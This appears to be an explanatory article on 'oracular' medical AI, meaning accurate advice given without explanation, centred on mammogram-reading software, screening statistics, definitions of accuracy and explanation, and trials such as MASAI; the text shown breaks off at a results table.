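# Oracular AI in Medicine: Accurate Advice Without Explanation

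## Clinical decision aids, deep learning and how accuracy is measured

In medicine, an oracular AI system is software that gives clinicians very accurate advice about patients with little or no explanation. Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced the category in 2017, and their example was software that reads mammograms, the breast X-rays that radiologists check for cancer.

In a typical case, a radiologist at a screening clinic reads a mammogram and finds nothing wrong. She then opens the software's result, which shows a score of 92 out of 100 for the left breast and a coloured patch over a small cluster of white specks. The specks are calcium, which is common in healthy breasts, and these look harmless to her. The screen shows nothing else, and she has to decide whether to call the woman back.

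In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models over about 130,000 old mammograms from a Norwegian hospital. One was Insight MMG, a commercial product from the Korean company Lunit, which gives each breast a score from 0 to 100% and marks the image when the score reaches 10%. The team then selected examinations that both models had placed in their top 5% for risk, but that both radiologists had called normal at the time and that were followed by two screening rounds without cancer. In about 70% of the 120 they reviewed, the software had marked only calcium specks. But calcium specks were also the only sign in a quarter of another 120 high-scoring mammograms that did show cancer, so a mark on calcium could be a false alarm or a tumour.

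Radiologists find it frustrating to work with tools that don't explain their results. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe breast radiologists they observed at a large American hospital. The software drew shapes around tissue it had classified as malignant and gave no further information. One radiologist objected that the marked tissue "looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal".

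### From written rules to trained networks

Both tools are decision aids, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. At the American hospital, regulatory guidelines required radiologists to form their own view before looking at the software's marks.

Decision aids are decades older than deep learning, and the early ones could give reasons. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and blood infections. It asked the physician questions about the patient. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, it then listed the bacteria that might be responsible, with its confidence in each and the reasons for including it, and recommended a course of drugs. Its knowledge consisted of about 500 rules.

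*The iOSC3 System* describes a later program of the same type, built for a cardiac intensive care unit. The unit's doctors helped write its IF-THEN rules. One such rule might be "IF blood pressure is below a certain limit and the heart is pumping too little blood, THEN increase drug A." A separate store holds facts about the patient, such as vital signs and the state of each infusion pump. An inference engine compares these facts with the IF part of each rule and applies the rules that match.

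Such a program reaches its advice by applying rules one after another, so it can print the rules it applied. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* describes this as showing the chain of reasoning steps, and names MYCIN as a program that did it. A doctor who disagrees with the advice can find the rule responsible and object that its limit is wrong for this patient. Showing the rules does not make the advice correct, however. MYCIN's method of combining confidence figures added noise, which limited how many steps it could chain together, and lecturers on AI now sometimes use it as a cautionary example.

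Rules for diagnosis are hard to write because, as *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* points out, experts find it easier to explain why one example belongs to a diagnosis than to describe the diagnosis in full. A radiologist who can recognise a suspicious shadow may be unable to list everything that makes a shadow suspicious. Older mammogram software partly avoided this problem by measuring features that people had chosen. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (2025) identifies this dependence on human-derived features as the limit of those older systems. Deep learning removes that dependence because the network finds the patterns itself from examples.

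### How training works

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, define deep learning as machine learning with neural networks that have multiple hidden layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces a score. Training sets the weights, and there may be many millions of them.

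It starts with an image. A digital mammogram measures roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, so to the network it is about six million brightness values. Early in training the weights are close to arbitrary and so is the score. Suppose the network gives 0.10, a 10% chance of cancer, for a breast in which a biopsy did find cancer. The training program compares the score with this known outcome and turns the gap into a single number, the loss. A common formula is

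loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is 1 if there was cancer and 0 if there was not. Here the loss is 2.3. A score of 0.90 would have brought it down to about 0.1.

Next comes the adjustment. For every weight, the program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

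new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

The program repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times, until the scores stop improving.

The image collections are large and unbalanced. *Reducing false-positive biopsies with deep neural networks* (2020) used just over a million images from 141,473 patients. Only 1,874 of the images, fewer than two in a thousand, showed a malignant lesion confirmed by biopsy. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test. The split matters because a network with millions of weights can nearly memorise its training images, so only its scores on other images measure its accuracy fairly.

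Nobody has to supply a reason at any point in this procedure. The network in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) learned from two kinds of label, one for whether each breast had a benign or malignant finding and one for where in the image the biopsied finding lay. Labels like these can teach a network to produce a score and a location, but they don't include why a radiologist or pathologist thought the tissue was cancerous. A right answer lowers the loss however the network reached it.

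A trained network is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and repeat the calculation exactly. But no entry in the list corresponds to a statement such as "this mass has a spiky edge", so there is no chain of rules to print. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025) describes Insight MMG's score as an estimated likelihood of malignancy based on features such as the shape and margin of a mass and the pattern of tiny calcium deposits. That description is useful as general information, but the radiologist with the score of 92 cannot learn from it which feature raised this woman's score.

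### A round of breast screening

Many of the examples in the debate over unexplained advice come from breast screening. The English programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

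Under the NHS's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast and two readers judge the images. This double reading is compulsory in England, and the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC) conditionally recommends it for organised screening programmes. In the United States, a single radiologist commonly reads the images with software support.

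*Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) requires a reader who wants to recall a woman for further tests to enter a reason in the national computer system, where the other readers can see it. Under the guidance, if the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to bring down a high recall rate. Arbitrators can reduce unnecessary recalls, but they cannot find a cancer in a case that nobody sends them. In Norway, each radiologist gives a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either of them sends the case to a consensus meeting.

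Recalled women go to an assessment clinic. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* prescribes more imaging, usually mammography and ultrasound, then a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy to collect tissue for study under a microscope. Specialists from the different disciplines then meet to agree the result for every woman who has had a biopsy.

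Everyone else receives a normal result and an invitation three years later. A few of these women develop symptoms in the meantime and are diagnosed with breast cancer. Cancers diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one is due are called interval cancers. England has about 3 for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). At least two reviewers re-examine the old mammogram, first without the images taken at diagnosis, so that hindsight does not bias them. In about 80% of interval cancers, the old mammogram shows no cancer. In 13%, the signs are so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7%, most readers would have caught them.

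Training and testing mammogram software requires labels showing which women had cancer. When a woman is recalled after a mammogram, a biopsy can show within weeks whether she has cancer. Women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so the label "no cancer" depends on waiting to see whether one appears.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A score can be judged right or wrong only after someone chooses a threshold above which it counts as a flag. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40 on Insight MMG's scale, which an earlier study had chosen so that the software would clear the same share of healthy women as an average radiologist. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

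Scales also differ between products. Transpara, another commercial reader, grades examinations from 1 to 10. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* explains that Transpara's makers calibrated the scale so that each grade receives about a tenth of screening mammograms. A grade of 10 therefore places a woman in the top tenth for risk but does not mean that she probably has cancer.

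With a threshold in place, every woman falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have cancer and get a flag, while false negatives (FN) have cancer and get none. False positives (FP) get a flag without having cancer, and true negatives (TN) have neither. The same counts work for human readers, with a recall in place of a flag. According to figures quoted by Martiniussen and colleagues, the whole Norwegian programme recalled 3.3% of women in 2017–2021, found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations at screening and had 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000. Per 10,000 examinations, that is 330 recalls, 62 of them with cancer, and 18 cancers diagnosed later.

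| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Norway, per 10,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all those screened who have the disease | (TP + FN) / everyone | 80 / 10,000 = 0.8% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 62 / 80 = 78% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the test clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,652 / 9,920 = 97% |
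| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | TP / (TP + FP) | 62 / 330 = 19% |

The last row shows that four in five of the women the programme recalls do not have cancer, even though it clears 97% of healthy women. England's figures are similar. NHS England (2025) reported 68,664 referrals for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 cancers, a positive predictive value of 24%.

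The cause is prevalence. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by more than a hundred to one, so a small error rate among them produces more recalls than all the cancers together. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives the relation as a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If Norway's readers found every cancer and their specificity stayed the same, their positive predictive value would rise only from 19% to 23%. With their present sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 76% in a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer. For this reason, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as more or less stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with the people who take it. An accuracy figure from a set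 of images with many added cancers can therefore mislead readers about what a flag means in ordinary screening.

Sensitivity depends on what counts as a miss. With 9 screen-detected and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the English programme has a sensitivity of 75%. But most of those interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. If only the 7% that most readers would have caught are counted as misses, sensitivity is about 98%. The 75% figure describes how well screening protects women between appointments, while the 98% figure is closer to a measure of the readers' skill. Different screening intervals also complicate comparisons between countries. Norway screens every two years and England every three, so English interval cancers have a year longer to appear.

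The same arithmetic applies to the radiologist with the unexplained high score. The Norwegian hospital's data covered 129,385 usable examinations, so flagging the top 5% would mean about 6,470 flags. The women had 947 cancers, including both screen-detected and interval cancers. Even if every cancer had been in the top 5%, 85% of the flags would have been false alarms, and Martiniussen and colleagues put the actual figure at slightly under 90%. A radiologist who overrules a flag at that threshold will usually be right, but the score does not help her recognise when she is wrong.

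## What makes a system oracular

The word "oracle" came into medical computing as a criticism. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) abandoned the design that had guided INTERNIST-1, their own diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh. They objected mainly to the role it left to the physician. The use of the word for systems that give accurate advice without explanation dates from 2017, and some of the researchers who introduced that meaning have since begun to use the word in a third sense.

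### The "Greek Oracle"

In the 1970s, the celebrated diagnostician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-1 with Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Randolph Miller, then a medical student, to diagnose diseases across the whole of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982) describes its knowledge base, which held profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results, with two ratings for each. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the "frequency", from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding.

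The program converted these ratings into points. A finding with an evoking strength of 1 added 4 points to a disease, a strength of 2 added 10 and a strength of 5 added 80. A disease lost up to 30 points for each expected finding the patient lacked, depending on the finding's frequency. It also lost points for findings it could not account for.

INTERNIST-1 scored every disease that could explain any of a patient's findings, then ranked the diseases by score. For a patient with jaundice and recent drinking but no fever, alcoholic hepatitis gained 10 points for the drinking and 4 for the jaundice. It lost 15 for the missing fever, because most patients with the disease have a fever, so its score was −1. After ranking the diseases, the program prompted the physician for more information to separate the leading candidates.

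Anyone with the profiles could check the program's arithmetic by hand, but Miller and his co-authors still listed its inability to explain its "thinking" among its deficiencies. They also judged it too unreliable for clinical use. On 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it did about as well as the hospital clinicians who had treated the patients and worse than the experts who discussed the cases for the journal.

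But greater accuracy would not have answered the complaint about oracles. In the oracle model, as Shortliffe described it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), physicians turned to the program for advice, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. This made poor use of their skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case. A consultation also took 60 to 90 minutes, according to Miller's *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (2010), partly because the user had to translate the case into the program's own vocabulary of findings. Few clinicians needed that much help, since they could usually do some of the diagnostic reasoning themselves, even in a hard case.

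The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, kept the knowledge base but gave the physician control. She could ask, for example, which diseases resemble acute gout and get a list within seconds. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, called the clinician the system's "pilot". He concluded that researchers should measure how well the physician does with the program, because the program's score on cases it analyses alone is a poor guide to that.

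In the 1990 sense, a program could explain its advice and still be an oracle. MYCIN could print the rules it had used, but like other oracular programs, it asked the questions and the physician answered them.

### The definitions of 2017

The newer meaning comes from Federico Cabitza, a computer engineer at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) warned in *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* about black boxes, models whose reasons for an output are hidden even from the engineers who develop them. They didn't use the word "oracular", but in August of that year Cabitza defined an oracular AI system as any decision aid that gives very accurate responses, with no more than one error in 20, and little or no explanation for them. He added that he knew of no such system in daily use on ordinary patients.

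Another paper from 2017, which Cabitza wrote with Camilla Alderighi, Raffaele Rasoini and Gian Franco Gensini, describes oracular systems as highly accurate ones that "cannot give reasonable explanations" of their advice. The August wording, "little or no explanation", concerns what the clinician receives, while "cannot" concerns what the system is able to produce. If a company sells a simple, readable risk formula but shows users only the final number, the product is oracular under the August wording, provided it is accurate enough, but not under the later one, because the company could display the reasons. The word "reasonable" also sets a standard of quality, so a system that could give only useless explanations would still count as oracular.

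Cabitza said in an interview with Kwon, in *Looking beyond the Hype of Machine Learning in Medicine*, that these systems give no explanation and are black boxes "even for their builders".

For most clinical questions, it seems better to define an oracular system by whether it gives reasons than by whether it can. A radiologist who sees an unexplained score of 92 is in the same position whether the reasons don't exist or are stored in a file she can't open. Whether the system can give reasons matters more when someone wants to fix the problem. A company can show how a simple formula works by redesigning a screen, but it may have no comparable way to turn the millions of weights in a neural network into reasons.

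### A third meaning

By 2025 Cabitza's group was also using "oracular" to describe how a system presents its advice. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza wrote that traditional decision aids have an "Oracular" format, offering a single authoritative recommendation, often with a persuasive explanation. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi considered most clinical decision aids oracular and objected that the format aims to persuade clinicians when it should promote dialogue. The group's alternative is a "judicial" protocol, which shows the clinician the case for each of two opposing diagnoses. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried it out with surgeons and radiologists in *From Oracular to Judicial*.

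This third meaning returns to the 1990 concern about who does the thinking and drops both of the 2017 conditions. In Fregosi's planned experiment, the traditional aid explains every recommendation and is wrong in one case out of five. It is a clear example of an oracle in the 2025 sense, but it doesn't qualify in the 2017 sense because it explains its recommendations and errs too often.

If clinicians in an experiment follow a wrong recommendation that comes with a persuasive explanation, the explanation may be the cause, so we can learn little from the result about how they treat advice without one.

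Only the 2017 sense of "oracular" describes a system that advises a clinician about a patient, gives very accurate answers, and offers little or no explanation for them. Accuracy is the hardest of these three criteria to define precisely.

### One error in 20

Cabitza's limit of one error in 20 sounds strict. In breast screening it is so loose that a useless program can meet it.

Suppose a program reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, as in Norway. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 98.5%, both slightly higher than the Norwegian programme's own figures. It finds 64 of the cancers and misses 16. Among the 9,920 women without cancer it raises about 149 false alarms. The total is 165 wrong answers, an error rate of 1.65%, which is well inside the limit. As a formula:

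error rate = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

A program that never recalls anyone is wrong only about the 80 women with cancer, so its error rate is 0.8%. It makes half as many errors as the other program but finds no cancers. Its error rate is also lower than the 2.9% of Norway's screening programme, which has 268 healthy women recalled and 18 interval cancers per 10,000 examinations.

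The limit allows 500 errors in 10,000 answers, so a program could miss all 80 cancers, flag 420 healthy women and still count as very accurate.

The overall error rate is uninformative here because nearly all the answers concern healthy women, and most of those are easy to get right. The first program's error rate looks quite different for different groups of women:

| Group | Women | Wrong answers | Error rate |
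|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 10,000 | 165 | 1.65% |
| Women without cancer | 9,920 | 149 | 1.5% |
| Women with cancer | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Women the program clears | 9,787 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Women the program flags | 213 | 149 | 70% |

A radiologist looking at a flagged mammogram faces the error rate in the last row, where 14 answers in 20 are wrong. When the program clears a mammogram, only about one answer in 600 is wrong. "One error in 20" describes neither rate, and it would be a very strict standard for flags. To meet it, a program that found 64 cancers could raise no more than three false alarms among 9,920 healthy women, a specificity of 99.97%.

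The limit also has the odd consequence that a program can lose its oracular status by moving to a different clinic, even if its software and explanations stay the same. Suppose the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reads images in a clinic where half the patients have cancer. Its error rate there would be 10.75%, more than twice what Cabitza allowed. It would exceed the limit once prevalence passed about 19%.

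### What "very accurate" has to mean

A better definition of accuracy has to exclude a program that never recalls anyone. Sensitivity and specificity together do this, because such a program has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity. Both figures need a stated threshold and must come from patients like those the system will be used on.

In the Kwon interview, Cabitza uses the phrase "discriminative accuracy", which means how well a system separates people with a disease from people without it. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A program that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The AUC is useful for comparing programs, but a radiologist can't tell from it how often the flags at her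 clinic are wrong.

No fixed minimum for these figures works for every task. Requiring 95% sensitivity would rule out double reading by radiologists, which reaches 78% in Norway and 75% in England when interval cancers count as misses. On an easier task, 95% might be poor. It makes more sense to compare the system with the clinicians who would otherwise do the work, as the INTERNIST-1 team did in 1982.

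This comparison also fits the purpose of the category. Unexplained advice puts a clinician in a difficult position when the adviser is right often enough that ignoring it would harm patients. If a system performs much worse than she does, she can usually set its advice aside. "Very accurate" therefore means, roughly, at least as good as competent clinicians at the same task, on both kinds of error. This standard is less precise than a threshold of one in 20, and people will disagree about borderline systems, especially those that do better than clinicians on one kind of error and worse on the other.

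Such a comparison is only as reliable as the labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini point out that medical observers often disagree, partly because they make mistakes and partly because what they are observing is ambiguous. In one example, people differed in how they identified and counted tumour cells in blood samples, which undermined the performance of software for the same task. Ziad Obermeyer, then at Harvard Medical School, used cat videos to explain the problem to Kwon. Everyone knows what a cat is, he said, but even the definition of sepsis is controversial, so it is hard to know who has it.

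Suppose expert reviewers label a set of X-rays and get 5% of them wrong. A perfect system would disagree with 5% of the labels and would appear to be exactly at Cabitza's limit. A system that had learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes could score higher, so evaluating against such labels cannot distinguish between very accurate systems.

Breast screening has better labels than most fields if evaluators wait for the interval cancers. If they had counted only the cancers found at screening in Norway, the radiologists' sensitivity would have been 100% (62 of 62).

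A system can also work badly for one group even when its average performance is good. Suppose that 20 of the 80 women with cancer have dense breast tissue, which can mask a tumour on a mammogram. A program might find 56 of the other 60 cancers but only 8 of these 20. Its overall sensitivity would still be 80%, but only 40% for women with dense breasts, compared with 93% for the others. An explanation might alert a radiologist to the problem in a particular case. Without one, she depends on someone having tested the program separately on women with dense breasts.

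Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini describe a real case involving patients with asthma. Researchers used the records of 14,199 people with pneumonia to train models that predicted who would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One model rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. This matched the records, in which 5.4% of patients with asthma had died, compared with 11.3% of those without. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home.

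Here the labels and the prediction were right, but the mistake was to go from predicting an outcome under existing care to advising a change in that care. Jonathan Chen, a physician and researcher at Stanford, made the general point to Kwon that an accurate prediction "does not tell you what to do about it". A decision aid therefore has to be accurate about the question the clinician is asking. A system that reads mammograms has an advantage here because it assesses whether a woman has breast cancer now, which is close to what the radiologist needs to know.

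### How little explanation is "little"

Here, an explanation means information about why the system gave a particular answer for a particular patient. General facts about the software, such as how many mammograms it was trained on or how well it performed in trials, do not count.

The coloured patch on the image is harder to classify. It shows the radiologist where the program found something suspicious, which is sometimes enough to dismiss a flag, for example when the patch covers a scar from an old operation. But if it covers a cluster of calcium specks, it does not show her how they differ from harmless ones, so it counts as "little" explanation.

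Other definitions would count the patch as a full explanation. Fregosi adopts one from research on explainable AI, which defines an explanation as any output meant to make the system's advice easier to understand and use. She notes that such outputs need not be explanations in the everyday sense, and treats displaying the system's confidence as one explanatory strategy. By that definition, hardly any commercial mammogram reader would be oracular, because nearly all display a score or a mark. The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but a buyer who reads that a product is "explainable" should ask which of the two definitions the seller is using.

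INTERNIST-1 displayed a lot of information but explained little. In a sample case from Miller's slides, the patient was a man over 55 with severe abdominal pain, a past heart attack and very high blood pressure. The program printed the findings under consideration and the two diagnoses it was comparing, a heart attack and a tear in the wall of the aorta. It also asked whether the patient had diabetes or a family history of Marfan syndrome. From this, a physician could tell what the program was working on, but not why one diagnosis was ahead of the other or which finding would have reversed the order.

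An explanation stops a system from being oracular only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. A program might flag a mammogram because of a marker on the film but print a plausible sentence about the irregular edge of a mass. The radiologist would still not know why the program flagged the image, and she would be less likely to realise that she doesn't know.

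A program may have a button that shows its reasons, which a busy physician never presses. This program is clearly not oracular under the "cannot" definition. Its status under the output definition is less clear, since no explanation reaches her. The sensible test is whether she could get the reasons in the time she has to decide. If she could see them with one click, the program offers an explanation and she has chosen to do without it. If the hospital has switched the button off, or the reasons take an hour to read, the program is oracular for her.

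Physicians do not always read the reasons they are given. Miller cites a 1980 trial by Clement McDonald and colleagues in which a computer reminded clinicians about events that might need action. The reminders worked, but adding references to the relevant medical literature did not make clinicians respond more often or read any of the articles, even though the researchers kept reprints close at hand. The parallel is loose, because those references supported general advice and did not explain a conclusion about one patient. Still, the trial suggests that some systems that are not oracular by definition will work like oracles in practice.

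### Black boxes and other similar ideas

"Black box" and "oracular" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, whether or not it is accurate. An oracular system must be accurate, so a badly trained network that flags mammograms almost at random is a black box but not oracular. An accurate, readable formula whose owner hides its workings is oracular but not a black box.

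In practice the two overlap a great deal. Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini blame this on the habit of judging models purely by accuracy, which favours opaque ones such as neural networks. The pneumonia researchers had also compared several models to find the most accurate. They could trace the odd result about asthma to intensive care because one of the models had explicit rules. They could not have checked the others this way.

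Oracular systems and inaccurate black boxes are easy to distinguish by definition, but they are very hard to tell apart at a workstation because both show a score and perhaps a patch of colour. A program can even move from one category to the other without any visible sign, for instance if a hospital buys new X-ray machines whose images differ from those in the training data. A single answer will not show whether a system is oracular, so the clinician has to learn this from evidence about many patients.

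Laboratory tests raise a different difficulty, because they may also count as oracular. Bioethics Today's *Planning for the Known Unknown* asks whether clinicians know how the machine that measures sodium in the blood works, and asks the same about drugs such as acetaminophen. Most do not know, and the machine prints a number without giving reasons. Medicine has relied on such machines for decades without much worry.

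A sodium analyser measures a defined quantity, so a laboratory can check it at any time with a sample whose sodium content is known. Nobody can prepare a reference mammogram for an AI score of 92, because the score estimates something that only a biopsy or the passage of time will settle. The closest equivalent is a collection of old cases with known outcomes. The INTERNIST-1 team kept such a collection and reran its textbook cases every two or three years, which Miller compared to calibrating laboratory machines with standard reagents.

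The analyser also leaves the medical judgement to the physician. When a sodium result is low, she still has to work out what caused it and what to do, but the mammogram reader's score is already most of a diagnosis. Some laboratory tests, however, now combine many measurements into a single risk score using a formula that physicians never see, which makes them more like the mammogram reader than the sodium analyser.

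The term "oracle AI" comes from another field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an AI system that only answers questions, and he discusses it as one way to control a machine far more intelligent than people. The idea is that a system limited to answering would have fewer ways to act on the world. The concept does not require answers to come without explanations, so such an oracle might give its reasons at length.

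Autonomous systems differ from oracular ones in who makes the decision. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, was the first autonomous AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. It produces a result without a specialist reading the photographs. An oracular system is a decision aid that gives its answer to a clinician, who decides. The same network could do either job, depending on how a hospital sets up the work. Software meant as an aid can also end up making the decisions, for example when a radiologist signs the reports but accepts every flag because she has no grounds for rejecting any.

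## Mammogram readers as the standard example

In 2017, Cabitza wrote in *Pros and Cons of Buying an Oracular AI System for Daily Decision-Making* that he knew of no oracular system in routine use. Mammogram readers, his example, are now in daily use. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) mentions their use in clinics in the United States and Hungary and in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region. Many Swedish regions have started using them too, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

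Researchers have also tested these products in studies of tens of thousands of women, so there is now evidence on whether they fit the definition. The products are much alike in offering little explanation. Whether they are very accurate depends on what a screening programme uses them for, and on whether a published figure describes the software alone or radiologists working with it. Most published figures describe the two together.

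### What the radiologist sees

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used Transpara, which ranks each examination against other screening mammograms on a scale from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that Transpara also marks suspicious calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions, and scores each one from 1 to 98. In the trial, these marks appeared only on examinations that scored 8 or higher, about 30% of the total, because too many marks might distract the radiologists or lead to needless recalls.

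*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a mammogram marked by the AI system Transpara. Transpara circled a small mass in red and put the number 84 beside it. The radiologists recalled the woman, who had an invasive cancer 5 mm across that had not reached her lymph nodes. The researchers, not Transpara, described the mass in the caption as "spiculated", which means that it has a spiky edge, a well-known sign of cancer.

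The missing reason is a minor problem for the radiologist here, because she can see the spiky edge inside the circle herself. It is a bigger problem when the circle surrounds calcium specks she has already judged harmless.

Mia, a mammogram reader from the British company Kheiron, calculates a value between 0 and 1 and recommends a recall if the value is above a threshold. It can outline up to three areas in yellow on each view of the breast. Kheiron offers six preset thresholds, so clinics that use different ones can get different recommendations for the same mammogram.

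Neither product shows which features of a marked area raised its score. In MASAI, most women's examinations scored 7 or lower, and for these the software gave the radiologist only the score, with no marked areas. Predicting a future cancer from a clear mammogram is a separate task.

### Four uses of the same score

A screening programme can use this output in at least four ways.

| Use | What the software's result affects | Who reads the mammogram |
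|---|---|---|
| Marking findings | Which areas the radiologist looks at again | The usual one or two radiologists |
| Sorting examinations | How many radiologists read the images | One radiologist for lower scores, two for high scores |
| Replacing the second reader | Whether the case goes to arbitration | One radiologist, plus arbitrators if she and the software disagree |
| Clearing low-risk examinations | Whether anyone reads the images | Nobody, if the score is low |

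Programmes can combine these uses, as MASAI did with sorting and marking. Still, a good result for one use is weak evidence for another, because a mistake by the software has different consequences in each. The usual radiologists may still find a tumour that the software fails to mark, but nobody will look for one in an examination that the software has cleared.

Averages across studies hide this difference. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations and found that programmes with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as conventional double reading and recalled the same share of women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three prospective studies and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using the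 figure because the studies had tested different things.

### Marking findings

According to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), more than 90% of American imaging centres were using an older, non-AI form of computer-aided detection for mammograms by 2016. It had done well in the experiments that led to regulatory clearance and insurance coverage, but large studies of ordinary practice then found that it increased recalls and made radiologists less accurate.

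Experiments with the newer software also look promising. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI and their specificity from 77% to 79%. They took about two and a half minutes per case with or without it. A specificity of 77% would mean recalling almost a quarter of healthy women, which no screening programme does, so the radiologists were clearly not reading as they would at work.

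Evidence from working clinics is therefore more useful. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and the recall rate did not change significantly. A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women, but its radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Any difference between results with and without AI could therefore partly reflect which radiologists used it and for which women.

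PRISM, an American trial, avoids that problem by assigning mammograms at random. UC Davis Health (2025), which leads the trial with UCLA, announced its $16 million in funding in September 2025. The researchers plan to include about 400,000 mammograms, most of them 3D, over two years at six medical centres in five states. A radiologist will read every mammogram and make the final decision, and in half the cases she will also have Transpara's output. The main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls, and the researchers will follow the women through cancer registries to count interval cancers. They will also survey radiologists about their trust in the software and whether they rely on it too much or too little. PRISM has not yet reported results.

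Marks on a mammogram fit the "without explanation" part of the definition well, since they give the radiologist advice about a particular patient without the reasons. These studies can't establish whether the advice is accurate, because they measured radiologists working with AI rather than the AI alone. A radiologist who is good at ignoring bad marks could get the same result with a mediocre product.

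### Sorting examinations for one or two readers

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

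The radiologist could see the score from the start. She read the images without marks, then turned on any marks before finishing the case. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, she was instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. She therefore needed a good reason to overrule a score that came without an explanation.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, presented the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines these results with counts from Hernström and colleagues and from Lund University. Every figure in the AI column is for radiologists working with AI.

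| MASAI result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
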